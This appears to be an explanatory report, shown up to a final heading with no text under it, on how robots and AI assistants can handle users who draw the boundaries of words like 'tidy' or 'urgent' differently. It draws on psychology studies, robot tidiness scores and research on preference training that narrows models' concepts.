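# Whose concept of tidy? How robots and assistants should act when their users draw a concept's boundary differently

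## What does it mean for two people to have different concepts of tidy?

Household robots and software assistants often serve several people, who give instructions in ordinary words, such as "tidy the living room", "flag the urgent messages" or "hide the offensive comments". These words have no exact definition. Two housemates can both know what "tidy" means and still disagree about whether the same room is tidy. A robot told to tidy the room must act on some version of the concept, and that version will suit some users better than others.

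Psychologists describe a concept by its intension and its extension. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) gives the usual definitions, in which the intension is the set of properties that decide what belongs under the concept and the extension is the set of things in the world to which it applies. If the intension of "tidy" is that few things are lying about, its extension is every room in which few things are lying about. A person's concept boundary is the line between the cases they count as falling under the concept and those they don't. Most cases are far from this line. People agree that an empty hotel room is tidy and that a flat after a burglary is not. They argue about the rooms in between, and Durstewitz and Buehler note from earlier research that people are largely unaware that others understand the word differently.

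### Threshold divergence

Suppose three housemates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share a living room and a robot. They all judge the room's tidiness by how many items, such as cups, shoes and magazines, are left out. Ana calls it tidy if at most 2 items are out, Ben if at most 5, and Chloe if at most 11.

| Items left out | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tidy | tidy | tidy |
| 4 | untidy | tidy | tidy |
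| 8 | untidy | untidy | tidy |
| 14 | untidy | untidy | untidy |

They disagree about two of these four rooms, but they would all rank the four in the same order. Every room that Ana calls tidy is also tidy to Ben, and every room that Ben calls tidy is also tidy to Chloe. This is threshold divergence, in which people use the same criteria but differ on how fully a case must meet them. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) describes the pattern this produces in data. When the cases are ordered from least to most often accepted, each person's answers form a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, and people differ only in where they switch.

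Real people are less crisp than the table. Ana will not go from a certain yes at two items to a certain no at three. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, therefore use a formula that gives only the probability of a yes:

Pr(yes) = e^(β − θ) / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here β is the case's position on the tidiness scale, and θ is the person's threshold on that scale. Ana tolerates the fewest items, so she has the highest θ. The chance of a yes is 50% when the case is at the threshold, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above. A robot that asks Ana once about a room near her boundary learns rather little about where the boundary is.

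### Criterion divergence

Ben could instead stop counting and call a room tidy when things lie where people use them, with the reading glasses beside the armchair and the remote control on the arm of the sofa. On Monday nothing is out, because someone has swept everything into a chest by the door. On Tuesday eight things are out, each where somebody uses it. Ana calls the room tidy on Monday and untidy on Tuesday, and Ben says the opposite.

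This is criterion divergence, in which people judge by different standards and so may rank the same cases in different orders. Making Ana more lenient would not make her agree with Ben, because any limit loose enough to admit Tuesday's eight items also admits Monday's bare floor. If the robot's only setting for each housemate is a degree of strictness, no value of that setting describes Ben.

Verheyen and Storms illustrate the same structure with sports. People who think a sport must be strenuous will accept hiking more readily than darts, while people who look for rules and competition will do the reverse. Verheyen and Storms fitted a statistical model that groups people by their answers, so they didn't need to know anyone's standard in advance. The model gives each group its own ordering of the cases and each person their own threshold. If a single group fits the data best, there is no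 evidence that people differ in anything but their thresholds. Among 250 first-year psychology students judging categories such as fish, tools and sports, they found differences in both thresholds and orderings.

A single disagreement does not show whether two people differ in their threshold or their criterion. If Ben calls Tuesday's room tidy and Ana does not, Ben may count stray objects as Ana does but allow more of them, or he may not be counting at all. A reversed pair, like Monday and Tuesday, is evidence that their criteria differ, but it is firm evidence only if both people answered carefully and would give the same answers again. Even if all three housemates adopted Ben's criterion, they could still set different thresholds for how many stray objects to allow.

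Some cases fall awkwardly between a difference in criteria and a difference in limits. Suppose that Ana and Chloe both count items left out, but Ana counts the guitar on its stand and Chloe does not. They share a criterion but assess one object differently. Verheyen and colleagues group such cases with differences in criteria. That seems right for a robot, because the two women will rank a room with the guitar and a room with a stray shoe differently, whatever their limits.

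Work on household robots suggests that Ben's complication is common. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then asked what had guided them. Their answers revealed four considerations: whether an item fits the room's layout, is easy to reach if used often, sits with related items, and is where most people would expect it. The researchers then represented a person as four weights, one per consideration, and scored an arrangement by the weighted sum.

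Two people can use the same criteria for tidiness and still rank places differently because they weight those criteria differently. One participant's answers gave a weight of 0.40 to ease of reach and 0.18 to keeping related things together, while another's gave 0.21 and 0.30. Suppose, with invented scores, that keeping the mugs beside the kettle rates 0.9 for reach and 0.4 for grouping, that keeping them in the cupboard with the other crockery rates 0.4 and 0.9, and that all else is equal. On these two criteria, the first participant prefers the kettle by 0.43 to 0.32, and the second prefers the cupboard by 0.35 to 0.31.

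*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) presents a robot test set based on more extreme styles of tidying. One type of user groups objects strictly by category, regardless of use, and another wants as many objects on view as the shelves will hold. A language model generated these users and their rooms, so the test set shows what a robot might have to cope with but not how common such people are.

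### Taste, mistakes and careless answers

Fashae and colleagues asked people for arrangements that felt natural and appropriate. They did not ask when a room stops being tidy, and the answers to those two questions can differ.

Suppose eight things are out and Chloe tells the robot to leave them. She may have the boundary described above, a limit of eleven, and believe the room is tidy. Or she may draw the line where Ana does and agree that the room is untidy, but not mind, which is a difference in taste. In both cases the robot should leave the things where they are, at least as far as Chloe is concerned, but the housemates have different things to discuss. If their concepts differ, Ana has been asking for a tidy room and Chloe has been providing what she considers a tidy room, so it would help to replace "tidy" with a number. If their tastes differ, a number won't help because they already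 agree on it, and they have to negotiate how much mess to live with and who clears it up.

In *Beyond Text*, Pessin and Munger (2026) offer some evidence that people keep the two judgements apart. They showed AI-generated pictures of rooms to 2,994 people in the United States and asked how messy each room was, from 0 to 100, and how its condition would affect a visitor's opinion of the occupant. Respondents rated rooms messed up by children as messier on average than rooms messed up by adults (81.0 against 76.7), but expected visitors to judge the occupant less harshly for the children's mess. However, the second question was about an imagined visitor's opinion, not the respondent's own tolerance, so the study only resembles Chloe's case.

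People may also not fully separate how they describe a room from what they expect of its occupant. The sociologists Thebaud, Ruppanner and Kornrich asked 327 men and 295 women to rate a photograph of a living area, and the two sexes saw the same amount of mess. But respondents rated the tidy version as less clean when told it belonged to "Jennifer" than when told it belonged to "John". Pessin and Munger found no such effect with a much larger sample and pictures of the occupants instead of names, so the earlier result is only tentative evidence.

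Correcting a factual mistake can change someone's answer without changing their concept. Suppose Chloe says the room is tidy because she believes three things are out, when another twelve are behind the sofa. When she sees them, she changes her answer, but her boundary stays at eleven. Ana and Chloe disagree because their concepts differ, so they still disagree after both see a correct count of eight items.

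Two people can disagree about concepts like these without either being wrong. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, use the philosophers' term "faultless disagreement" for this, and they point out that even scientific concepts change. Pluto stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers adopted a new criterion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the corresponding point about annotators, the people who label examples used to train or test AI models. It concludes that there is no single correct label to uncover for concepts that most people understand but cannot define precisely.

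Finally, Chloe may tap "tidy" on her phone without looking at the picture, and a careless answer carries no information about her boundary. Pessin and Munger removed 52 of their 3,078 recruits for failing an attention check before they saw any rooms. A robot at home has no such filter, and it can't distinguish careless answers from sincere ones in a list of yeses and noes.

### Shared and separable outcomes

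Ana, Ben and Chloe also work together, and an assistant flags the "urgent" messages in their team's inbox. Ana calls a message urgent when a customer has waited more than a day, Ben when a deadline falls today, and Chloe when it comes from her manager. Their criteria are very different, but this hardly matters because the assistant can give each user their own flags, which makes the flags a separable outcome. The living room is a shared outcome, because it can be in only one state at a time and all three have to live in it.

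Gmail's Priority Inbox, which Google launched in 2010, adapted to each user in two steps that correspond roughly to the two kinds of divergence. It added a personal correction to a model common to all users, then gave each user a personal threshold for what counted as important. In *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater tested this on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The common model alone was wrong on 45% of them. Personal models reduced the error to 38%, and personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. These percentages overstate how often the system failed in daily use, since people mostly mark a message by hand when the software has got it wrong.

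Google's newer AI Inbox is personal in the same way. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it infers who matters to a user from signals such as whom they email often. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* states that the feature does not support delegated inboxes, which are inboxes that the owner lets other people manage.

Whether an outcome is separable depends on what the system controls, not on the word itself. If the team's assistant also decides which message gets answered first, there is only one queue, so the outcome of applying "urgent" is shared, like the state of the sofa. But a desk that only Ana uses can follow her standard, even if it is in the common room.

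### Average, segment or surface

A system whose users draw a boundary differently can respond in three broad ways. The first is to average their boundaries into one. The mean of the original limits of 2, 5 and 11 items is 6, but if a robot leaves six items lying around, both Ana and Ben will call the room untidy. Once Ben judges tidiness by where things lie instead of how many there are, it is unclear what the system would average.

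The system can segment users by dividing them into groups and keeping a separate boundary for each. When every group has one member, this is personalisation. It suits the inbox well, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do in the living room, where three housemates with different boundaries share one floor. Alternatively, the system can tell the housemates that Ana means two items and Chloe means eleven, so that they can decide what to do about the difference. This takes time and may cause an argument, and the robot still needs something to do until they decide.

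Research on language models has considered similar responses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when asked to. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together, and is named after the "Overton window", the range of views the public finds acceptable.

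Segmenting is close to steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. Surfacing resembles Overton pluralism, but an Overton answer lays out a range of views for any reader, while the robot tells particular people that they disagree with each other. Averaging has no real counterpart. Distributional pluralism also starts from the whole population, but it keeps the spread of answers that an average removes. A robot built on it would tidy to Ana's limit on a third of evenings, to Ben's on another third and to Chloe's on the rest. Sorensen and colleagues object to fitting models to an average preference because doing so treats human variation as noise. They also accept that randomness is a poor fit where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

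## How often do people's concepts differ, and do they notice?

### Borderline cases

In 1973 the linguist William Labov published a study of the line between cups and bowls. A cup that gets wider and shallower eventually becomes a bowl, and Labov found that people disagreed about when. They also disagreed more about odd vessels than about typical ones, according to the summary in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

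McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found the same pattern across a range of everyday categories. They gave 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked in two separate sessions whether each item belonged. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed with each other about items such as bookends, and frequently reversed their own earlier decisions. In one category, 2% of answers went against the majority for an item that other students had rated 9.42 out of 10 for typicality, compared with 47% for an item rated 8.04.

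The reversals suggest another explanation for disagreement between people. If bookends are so close to everyone's boundary that each student is more or less guessing, two students will often give different answers even though their boundaries are in the same place. Ana might also call the living room tidy at breakfast and untidy at dinner, though nobody has moved anything. To show that Ana and Ben have different concepts, a researcher has to show that they disagree with each other more often than each of them changes their own answer.

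Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that most of it fits a simple account in which people judge how closely an item resembles their idea of a typical member, and say yes if the resemblance passes some threshold. Some of the exceptions were things that look like one kind of thing but have the underlying nature of another. In an earlier experiment, Hampton had described a creature born to two zebras that looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third of the participants said it was really a zebra. This looks like criterion divergence, with some people going by parentage and others by looks. But Hampton adds that some participants may have believed that a diet really could change what an animal is, in which case they differed about biology and not about the concept.

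### Thresholds or criteria?

The mixture model that Verheyen and Storms fitted to their 250 students' answers gives an idea of how common each kind of divergence is. The eight categories had 24 items each, including clear members, clear non-members and borderline cases. A model with more groups can always fit the answers more closely, so they penalised complexity, accepting a second group only if it improved the fit enough to justify a new ordering of all 24 items.

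| Category | Groups | Share of students in each | Correlation between the groups' orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | – |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

For fruits, vegetables and furniture, differences in threshold were enough to explain the disagreements. For the other five categories, the explanation also required differences in criteria. The smallest group had 52 members, so these differences were not limited to a few unusual people.

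The groups still agreed about most things, as the correlations show. The two sports groups put most activities in a similar order but disagreed about a few, including chess, billiards, darts and hiking. On the model's scale, where a higher number means people accept an item more readily, one group placed darts at 0.38 and hiking at −1.25, while the other placed hiking at 0.45 and darts at −0.95. When Verheyen and Storms fitted a single ordering to everyone, its predictions for these activities fell between the two groups' values and matched neither group.

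To find out what the groups cared about, Verheyen and Storms had other students list the attributes that matter for each category and judge which items have them. How physically demanding an activity is helped to predict the order in both sports groups. It was the only predictor in one group, while in the other it also mattered whether the activity has rules, takes place indoors and is done individually. So the groups shared a main criterion but one added others, much as two housemates might both dislike clutter while only one also minds whether the books are in order.

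Verheyen and Storms warn that their method may split a continuous range of weights into separate groups. They also had only one set of answers from each student, so they could not tell whether a student would fall into the same group on another day. They chose items that people were likely to argue about, so their results are weak evidence of how often such disagreements come up in ordinary life. The results also don't show whether "tidy" is more like "fruit", for which a robot would need only a strictness setting for each user, or more like "sport".

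### How many versions of one word?

Marti and colleagues tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold, and they asked every question twice to allow for inconsistent answers. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person in the animal group got one target, such as the finch, and 36 pairs drawn from the other nine animals. For each pair, they said which animal was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

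When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases. Marti and colleagues put the agreement between two different people at 50%. If everyone had the same concept and only answered somewhat inconsistently, the two figures would be equal, because another person's answer would predict someone's second answer as well as their own first answer did.

The comparison has two problems. Both rounds took place in one sitting, so people may have remembered some of their first answers. The 50% is also puzzling if it measures plain agreement. If a share *p* of people choose the penguin, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. An average of 50% would therefore need an even split on every question, and the values as low as 33% that Marti and colleagues report would be impossible. The figure must come from some other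 calculation, so it is hard to say how large the gap is.

Their clustering analysis does not depend on the 50% and is better evidence. It treats each person's 36 answers as a string of zeros and ones, and starts with everyone in one cluster. The program then takes each person in turn and calculates how probable their string would be in each existing cluster, given the other members' answers, and in a new cluster. It multiplies each probability by the size of the existing cluster, or by 1 for a new one, and reassigns the person at random in proportion to the results. Before their answers are considered, a person with 99 others already in clusters has only a 1% chance of starting a new one. The clusters settle after many passes through the sample.

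The program also assumes that two people in the same cluster will disagree on 12% of questions, as often as people disagreed with themselves. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore not enough to split a cluster.

With about 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Nearly everyone could still belong to one cluster, so they also calculated the chance that two random people share a cluster. It ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

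A sample of 100 will miss rare variants. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have caught only some of them. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of clusters with exactly one and exactly two members. Suppose that 100 people fall into 10 clusters, of which 4 have one member and 2 have two. The formula adds about 4 unseen clusters, for a total of 14. The reasoning is that if many variants have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. Using a refined version of the formula, Marti and colleagues estimated that the wider population has between about 5 and 50 variants of each concept.

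In a second task, a thousand people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?", again twice each. Their answers were consistent 86% of the time, and the researchers found 6 to 11 clusters per animal, close to the first result. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were split on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that those people may have the same idea of a seal but different ideas of "graceful". That kind of difference would be more relevant to the housemates, because "graceful", like "tidy", is an evaluative adjective.

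The study's main weakness for this report is that it uses similarity judgements as a proxy for concepts. Two people could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin because they are comparing different features, yet agree about which birds are finches. The number of clusters is therefore not the number of different concept boundaries. The participants were also fairly similar to one another, since they all lived in the United States and worked on online platforms. Marti and colleagues expect that a more varied sample, or questions about more awkward cases, would reveal even more variation.

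### Do people notice?

On every trial, Marti and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer. The typical guess was about two thirds, and it barely changed whether almost nobody agreed or about 80% did. Guesses clearly rose only when more than about 80% agreed.

Two thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about other people's answers, but people with very unusual views made the same guess as people in a clear majority. Marti and colleagues doubt that laziness explains this, because participants did raise their guesses for the most widely shared answers and answered the similarity questions consistently. Psychologists have long known that people tend to overestimate how many others think as they do, a tendency called the false consensus effect.

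If the same holds for rooms, which Marti and colleagues did not test, Ana and Chloe probably each believe that most people draw the line roughly where she does. When Chloe leaves eight things out, Ana may not realize that Chloe considers the room tidy, and may decide that Chloe is lazy. If a robot relies on its users to report that they mean different things by "tidy", it may not find out for a long time.

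An obvious remedy is to ask people what they mean, and Durstewitz and Buehler tested how much such answers reveal. They had 125 people define nine everyday nouns by completing sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters. A language model converted each definition into a vector, a list of numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings got similar vectors. The researchers could then measure how far apart any two people's definitions were.

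On their scale, where 1 would mean identical definitions, average similarity ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". People differed most over the broadest word in each family, so they differed more over "plant" than over "flower" or "rose". Between 65% and 73% of the variation in distances between definitions came from particular people whose definitions were consistently close to everyone else's or consistently far away. Some of this may reflect how people write, especially as four fifths of the participants were not native English speakers.

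Participants also chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of each concept. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that people would pick the description closer to their own definition. This was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when they used a different participant's definition. Participants matched their own earlier choices far more often, giving the same answer to repeated questions 89.3% of the time.

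A person's own definition was therefore only slightly more useful than a stranger's. Better software might extract more from the same sentences, and nine nouns are a small sample. Still, if "tidy" works the same way, the robot will learn more about Ana's boundary by asking her about actual rooms than by asking her for a definition.

### Seeing the mess and clearing it up

Researchers who study mess have mostly wanted to explain why women do more housework than men. In *I still don't think you need to vacuum every week*, Munger says his experiment with Pessin began as an argument at home. He thought some rooms were fine when she thought they were messy. He put this down to personal preference and suggested that if she wanted the place extra clean, she should clean it herself. She replied that his preference came from what society expects of men and women.

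*Good Housekeeping, Great Expectations* (Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner, 2021) found that men and women agreed on how messy a room was and how urgently it needed cleaning. The study used the photographs of "John's" and "Jennifer's" living area, and each participant saw either a cluttered version, with dirty dishes on the counter and clothes strewn about, or a much tidier one. The results don't support the popular theory that men don't see mess, and there was no sign that men were more willing to leave it.

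Participants differed more in what they expected of John and Jennifer than in what they saw. *Men do see the mess* (Thebaud, 2019) reports that they thought Jennifer would bear more of the responsibility for housework, especially if she had a full-time job, a spouse and children. But when the room was cluttered, they judged John's character more severely than Jennifer's, though they did not expect visitors to think worse of him than of her.

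Pessin and Munger reached a similar conclusion about responsibility. Men and women again rated the rooms as equally messy. Pessin and Munger told respondents whether the pictured person and their spouse had jobs, then asked who was mainly responsible for cleaning, on a five-point scale. A full-time job reduced a person's share by about one point, and being a woman increased it by roughly a quarter of a point. Most of that increase fell on women in couples where both partners worked full time. Women were also more likely than men to say that cleaning was the woman's job.

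These expectations may not be purely moral. In *Housework as a Woman's Job?*, Auspurg and Düval (2024) point out that when people hear about "a woman" and "a man", they may imagine that the woman earns less and so has less bargaining power or more time at home. About 1,200 people in a German survey judged how hypothetical couples should divide housework, and the researchers could override such assumptions by adding details about the couple's work. Assumptions about who has a job can't fully explain Pessin and Munger's result, because their respondents knew that both partners worked full time, but they didn't know what either earned.

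So the evidence suggests that quarrels between men and women about housework come more from different expectations about who should act than from a general difference in what the two sexes see. Any two housemates may still see the same room differently. In Pessin and Munger's data, men and women gave the same average rating, but individuals of both sexes varied widely. Almost everyone rated the tidy rooms below 20 out of 100, while ratings of the rooms that adults had messed up ranged from low scores to the maximum, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points.

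The pictures probably account for only part of this spread. Pessin and Munger had three AI models rate the images for messiness and regenerated the outliers, and room type and furniture quality each shifted people's ratings by only a few points. But some people may use the top of a scale more freely than others. And without repeat ratings of the same picture, like those Marti and colleagues collected for animals, there is no way to separate lasting differences between people from passing ones.

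Even with perfectly reliable ratings, a robot would need to know each user's threshold for calling a room tidy on whatever scale it uses to score rooms.

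## What does a robot or assistant count as tidy by default?

When Ana, Ben and Chloe first switch on their robot, it has no record of their thresholds for tidiness, so its developers must already have chosen a default threshold. They must also have chosen the scale for that threshold by deciding what makes one scene tidier than another.

### How a tidiness score works

A tidiness score is a trained model's numerical rating of how tidy a scene is. In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) use one to guide a robot arm that tidies tables without anyone specifying where each object should go. They needed many scored pictures, which they got by starting with tidy tables and making them messy.

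Working by hand in a simulator, they designed 413 templates for coffee tables, dining tables, office desks and bathrooms. One template has the fork to the left of the plate and the knife to the right, and another has both on the left. A program then took a table that fitted a template and moved randomly chosen objects to random positions, one at a time. Played backwards, the sequence shows a messy table becoming tidy. Scene t in a sequence of T scenes gets the score

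ψ = (t − 1) / (T − 1)

With five scenes, the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Kee and colleagues produced 224,225 scenes and trained an image network to predict the score from the picture alone.

The formula counts only random moves, so a table one move away from its template scores 0.75 whether it holds two objects or nine. Kee and colleagues argue that templates can describe any tidy arrangement a person might create, but they designed at most 16 templates for each set of objects. If nobody made a template with the reading glasses beside the book, the network has no example in which that arrangement is fully tidy.

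The robot also needs a planner, a program that chooses which object to move and where. It tests a move by cutting the object out of the camera picture, pasting it somewhere else and scoring the result. There are far too many sequences of moves to check them all, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising ones. At each step it explores the move with the highest value of

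Q / Nₐ + c √(2 ln N / Nₐ)

where Q is the total value found after that move, Nₐ is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the current scene, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves the search has rarely tried. A new scene's value is 70% its tidiness score and 30% the result of a quick trial run, which counts as 1 if the table ends up fully tidy and 0 if it doesn't. The arm then makes the move that the search visited most, takes a new picture and starts again. It stops when the score passes a cut-off.

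### Where the robot stops

To choose the cut-off, Kee and colleagues showed 17 people sequences of scenes from the robot's tidying and asked which scenes were tidy. Each person's cut-off for a sequence was the lowest score among the scenes they called tidy.

| Type of table | Average cut-off | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee table | 0.8223 | ± 0.1230 |
| Office desk | 0.8310 | ± 0.0892 |
| Bathroom | 0.8632 | ± 0.0799 |
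| Dining table | 0.9017 | ± 0.0895 |
| Overall | 0.8486 | ± 0.0423 |

The robot uses 0.85 for every table and every user. By these averages, it will stop a little early on some dining tables and keep tidying too long on some coffee tables. Kee and colleagues don't say whether the spreads are between people or between sequences, so their figures don't show how far the 17 people differed.

The method also tends to overstate people's cut-offs. Suppose a sequence jumps from 0.70 to 0.88. Someone who would accept anything above 0.75 accepts only the second scene, so the survey records their cut-off as 0.88.

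Some people who seem strict may instead be using different criteria. Kee and colleagues suggest that people set a higher cut-off for dining tables because they want cutlery placed for use, and they acknowledge that their score often overlooks what objects are for. Someone who rejects a neat table because the fork is in the wrong place will appear in the survey to have a high cut-off. No cut-off would suit Ben, though one of 0.95 might suit Ana.

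Of the scenes that the network had not seen in training and scored above 0.85, 92.2% were fully tidy according to the templates. But only 71.8% of the fully tidy scenes scored above 0.85, so the robot would start rearranging more than a quarter of the tables that its developers had defined as tidy. With a lower cut-off, the robot would leave more of those tables alone, but also more untidy ones.

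The robot reached its cut-off in 88.5% of simulated trials and 17 of 20 real ones, so it can meet its own standard. To test whether it met other people's standards, Kee and colleagues let the participants rearrange pictures of tables until they were satisfied. The participants moved objects a total of 57.2 cm on average in the robot's scenes, compared with 65.3 cm and 88.2 cm for two earlier methods. Some scenes showed partly tidied tables, so people would probably change less on a finished one.

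In a further test, the 17 participants rated scenes from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose with the tidiness score but also varied more at higher scores, which Kee and colleagues attribute to personal standards. If they are right, people disagree most at the scores where the robot has to decide whether to stop. The evidence is thin, with 255 ratings spread over 100 scenes, and some of the variation may come from the scenes themselves. Pessin and Munger found the opposite with pictures of rooms, where people agreed more about the tidy rooms than the messy ones.

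### Two other scores

Xu and Hsu (2023), in *Tidy Up the Table*, had also trained a score by scattering tidy tables, but they used only the order of the scenes. In any pair from the same sequence, the earlier scene counts as tidier. The network learns a score r that makes these orderings likely under the formula

Pr(A is tidier than B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This avoids assuming that every random move does the same damage. Xu and Hsu observed that one move can spoil a tidy table, while a messy table needs several more before it looks any worse. Kee and colleagues, by contrast, subtracted 0.25 from the score for each move.

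In a survey by Xu and Hsu, over 90% of participants put grouping objects of similar type and function ahead of visual neatness. Xu and Hsu therefore had the language model GPT-4 decide which objects belong together, and used a learned score only to choose exact positions. Thirty people judged the finished tables, and on average more than 90% approved of the grouping and of the neatness. When the system only checked that objects did not collide, approval of the neatness dropped to 30.1%. The survey suggests that many people share a main criterion, but they may still group the same objects differently.

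*TidyFlow* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the robot-vacuum maker Roborock, uses written criteria instead of learned ones. Its score is a weighted average of six measures. The last column of the table shows how often the formula agreed with the people surveyed about which of two layouts did better on each measure.

| Measure | What raises it | Weight | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
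| Compactness | related objects are close together | 0.30 | 66.67% |
| Alignment | related objects form a row or column | 0.20 | 87.50% |
| Centering | the objects as a whole are near the middle | 0.20 | 50.00% |
| Orientation | objects face the same way as in a reference layout | 0.15 | 83.27% |
| Clearance | each object has space around it | 0.15 | 62.50% |
| Group organisation | objects are nearer to their own group than to others | 0.10 | 85.71% |

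TidyFlow generates 32 layouts, discards any in which objects collide or hang over the edge, and picks the one with the highest score, without applying a cut-off.

Qian and colleagues set the weights before they surveyed anyone. Centering makes up 18% of the score (the weights add up to 1.10), yet the formula's measure of centering matched people's judgments no better than chance. The agreement rates are rough because they come from only ten pairs of layouts.

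The 47 respondents whose answers the researchers kept also ranked six layouts for each of ten tables. The overall score put 73.33% of pairs in the same order as people did, and its rank correlation with them was 0.55. The researchers probably compared the score with one combined ranking, because ten sets of six layouts contain 150 pairs and 73.33% of 150 is exactly 110. If so, the comparison doesn't measure how much the respondents agreed with each other. By contrast, Fashae and colleagues estimated separate weights for each person.

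### Where most people would put it

Researchers have often defined tidiness in whole houses by where each object belongs. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) built a simulated test for household robots from the answers of 372 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's furniture and appliances into places where the object would be after tidying, places where it might be in a messy house, and places where it would never be. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room.

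A place counts as correct if more than half of the ten people chose it. If six would keep bananas on the counter, a robot that puts them there gets full marks on the main measure, whatever the other four said. Kant and colleagues also report a softer measure, which would give the robot 0.6. But if no place in a simulated house has a majority for some object, that object never appears in the house, so the test leaves out some of the most disputed cases.

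People disagreed most about fruit, medicines and packaged food. Packaged food, for example, could go in a cabinet, on a shelf, on the counter or in the fridge. They agreed more about sporting goods, tools and stationery, which tend to have a specific place. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, conventionally a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.6. This overstates how much people agreed, because for this analysis they kept only the eight answers out of ten that agreed best.

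Later tests also use a single answer key. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) scores a tidied room by the proportion of items stored correctly, and *RoboTidy* (2025) represents tidying as a list of objects and the containers they go into. A robot that does well on such tests has learned where most people, or the test's designers, put things.

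### One reward for everyone

Language models now supply part of a robot's default too. Xu and Hsu used GPT-4 to group objects, and Qian and colleagues used Qwen 3.7 Plus to plan the layouts that TidyFlow learned from. What such a model puts together depends partly on its training on human preferences.

In the usual method, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model typically uses the same formula as Xu and Hsu's tidiness score. It gives each answer one number, whoever is asking. Developers then train the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of this training:

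new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty, so a model can end up almost always giving an answer that only a slight majority of annotators prefer. Suppose a model originally recommends the cupboard and the hooks equally often for storing mugs, and 55% of annotators prefer the cupboard. The cupboard's reward is then about 0.2 higher. The trained model recommends the cupboard 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 10, and 98% with β = 20.

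Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether models lose variety in their concepts. They compared five pairs of small open models, where one model in each pair had extra training on human or AI-generated preferences. To simulate a population, they gave each model personas with different ages, jobs and home towns, or increased the randomness of its answers. They then asked the models the similarity questions that Marti and colleagues had asked people.

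For the human answers, the estimated probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most of the simulated populations, it was much lower. Preference training lowered the probability by about 0.08 on average, although in one pair of models it sometimes raised it.

Murthy and colleagues also asked which colour goes with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". People scored 15.82 on a measure of how much more answers differ between individuals than one individual's answers vary. Every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5, so most of the gap between models and people existed without it. Adding irrelevant or scrambled text to the prompt increased the variety of answers more than assigning personas did, so telling a model to answer as Ben may not be enough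 for it to use Ben's concept.

### Do newer models still have this problem?

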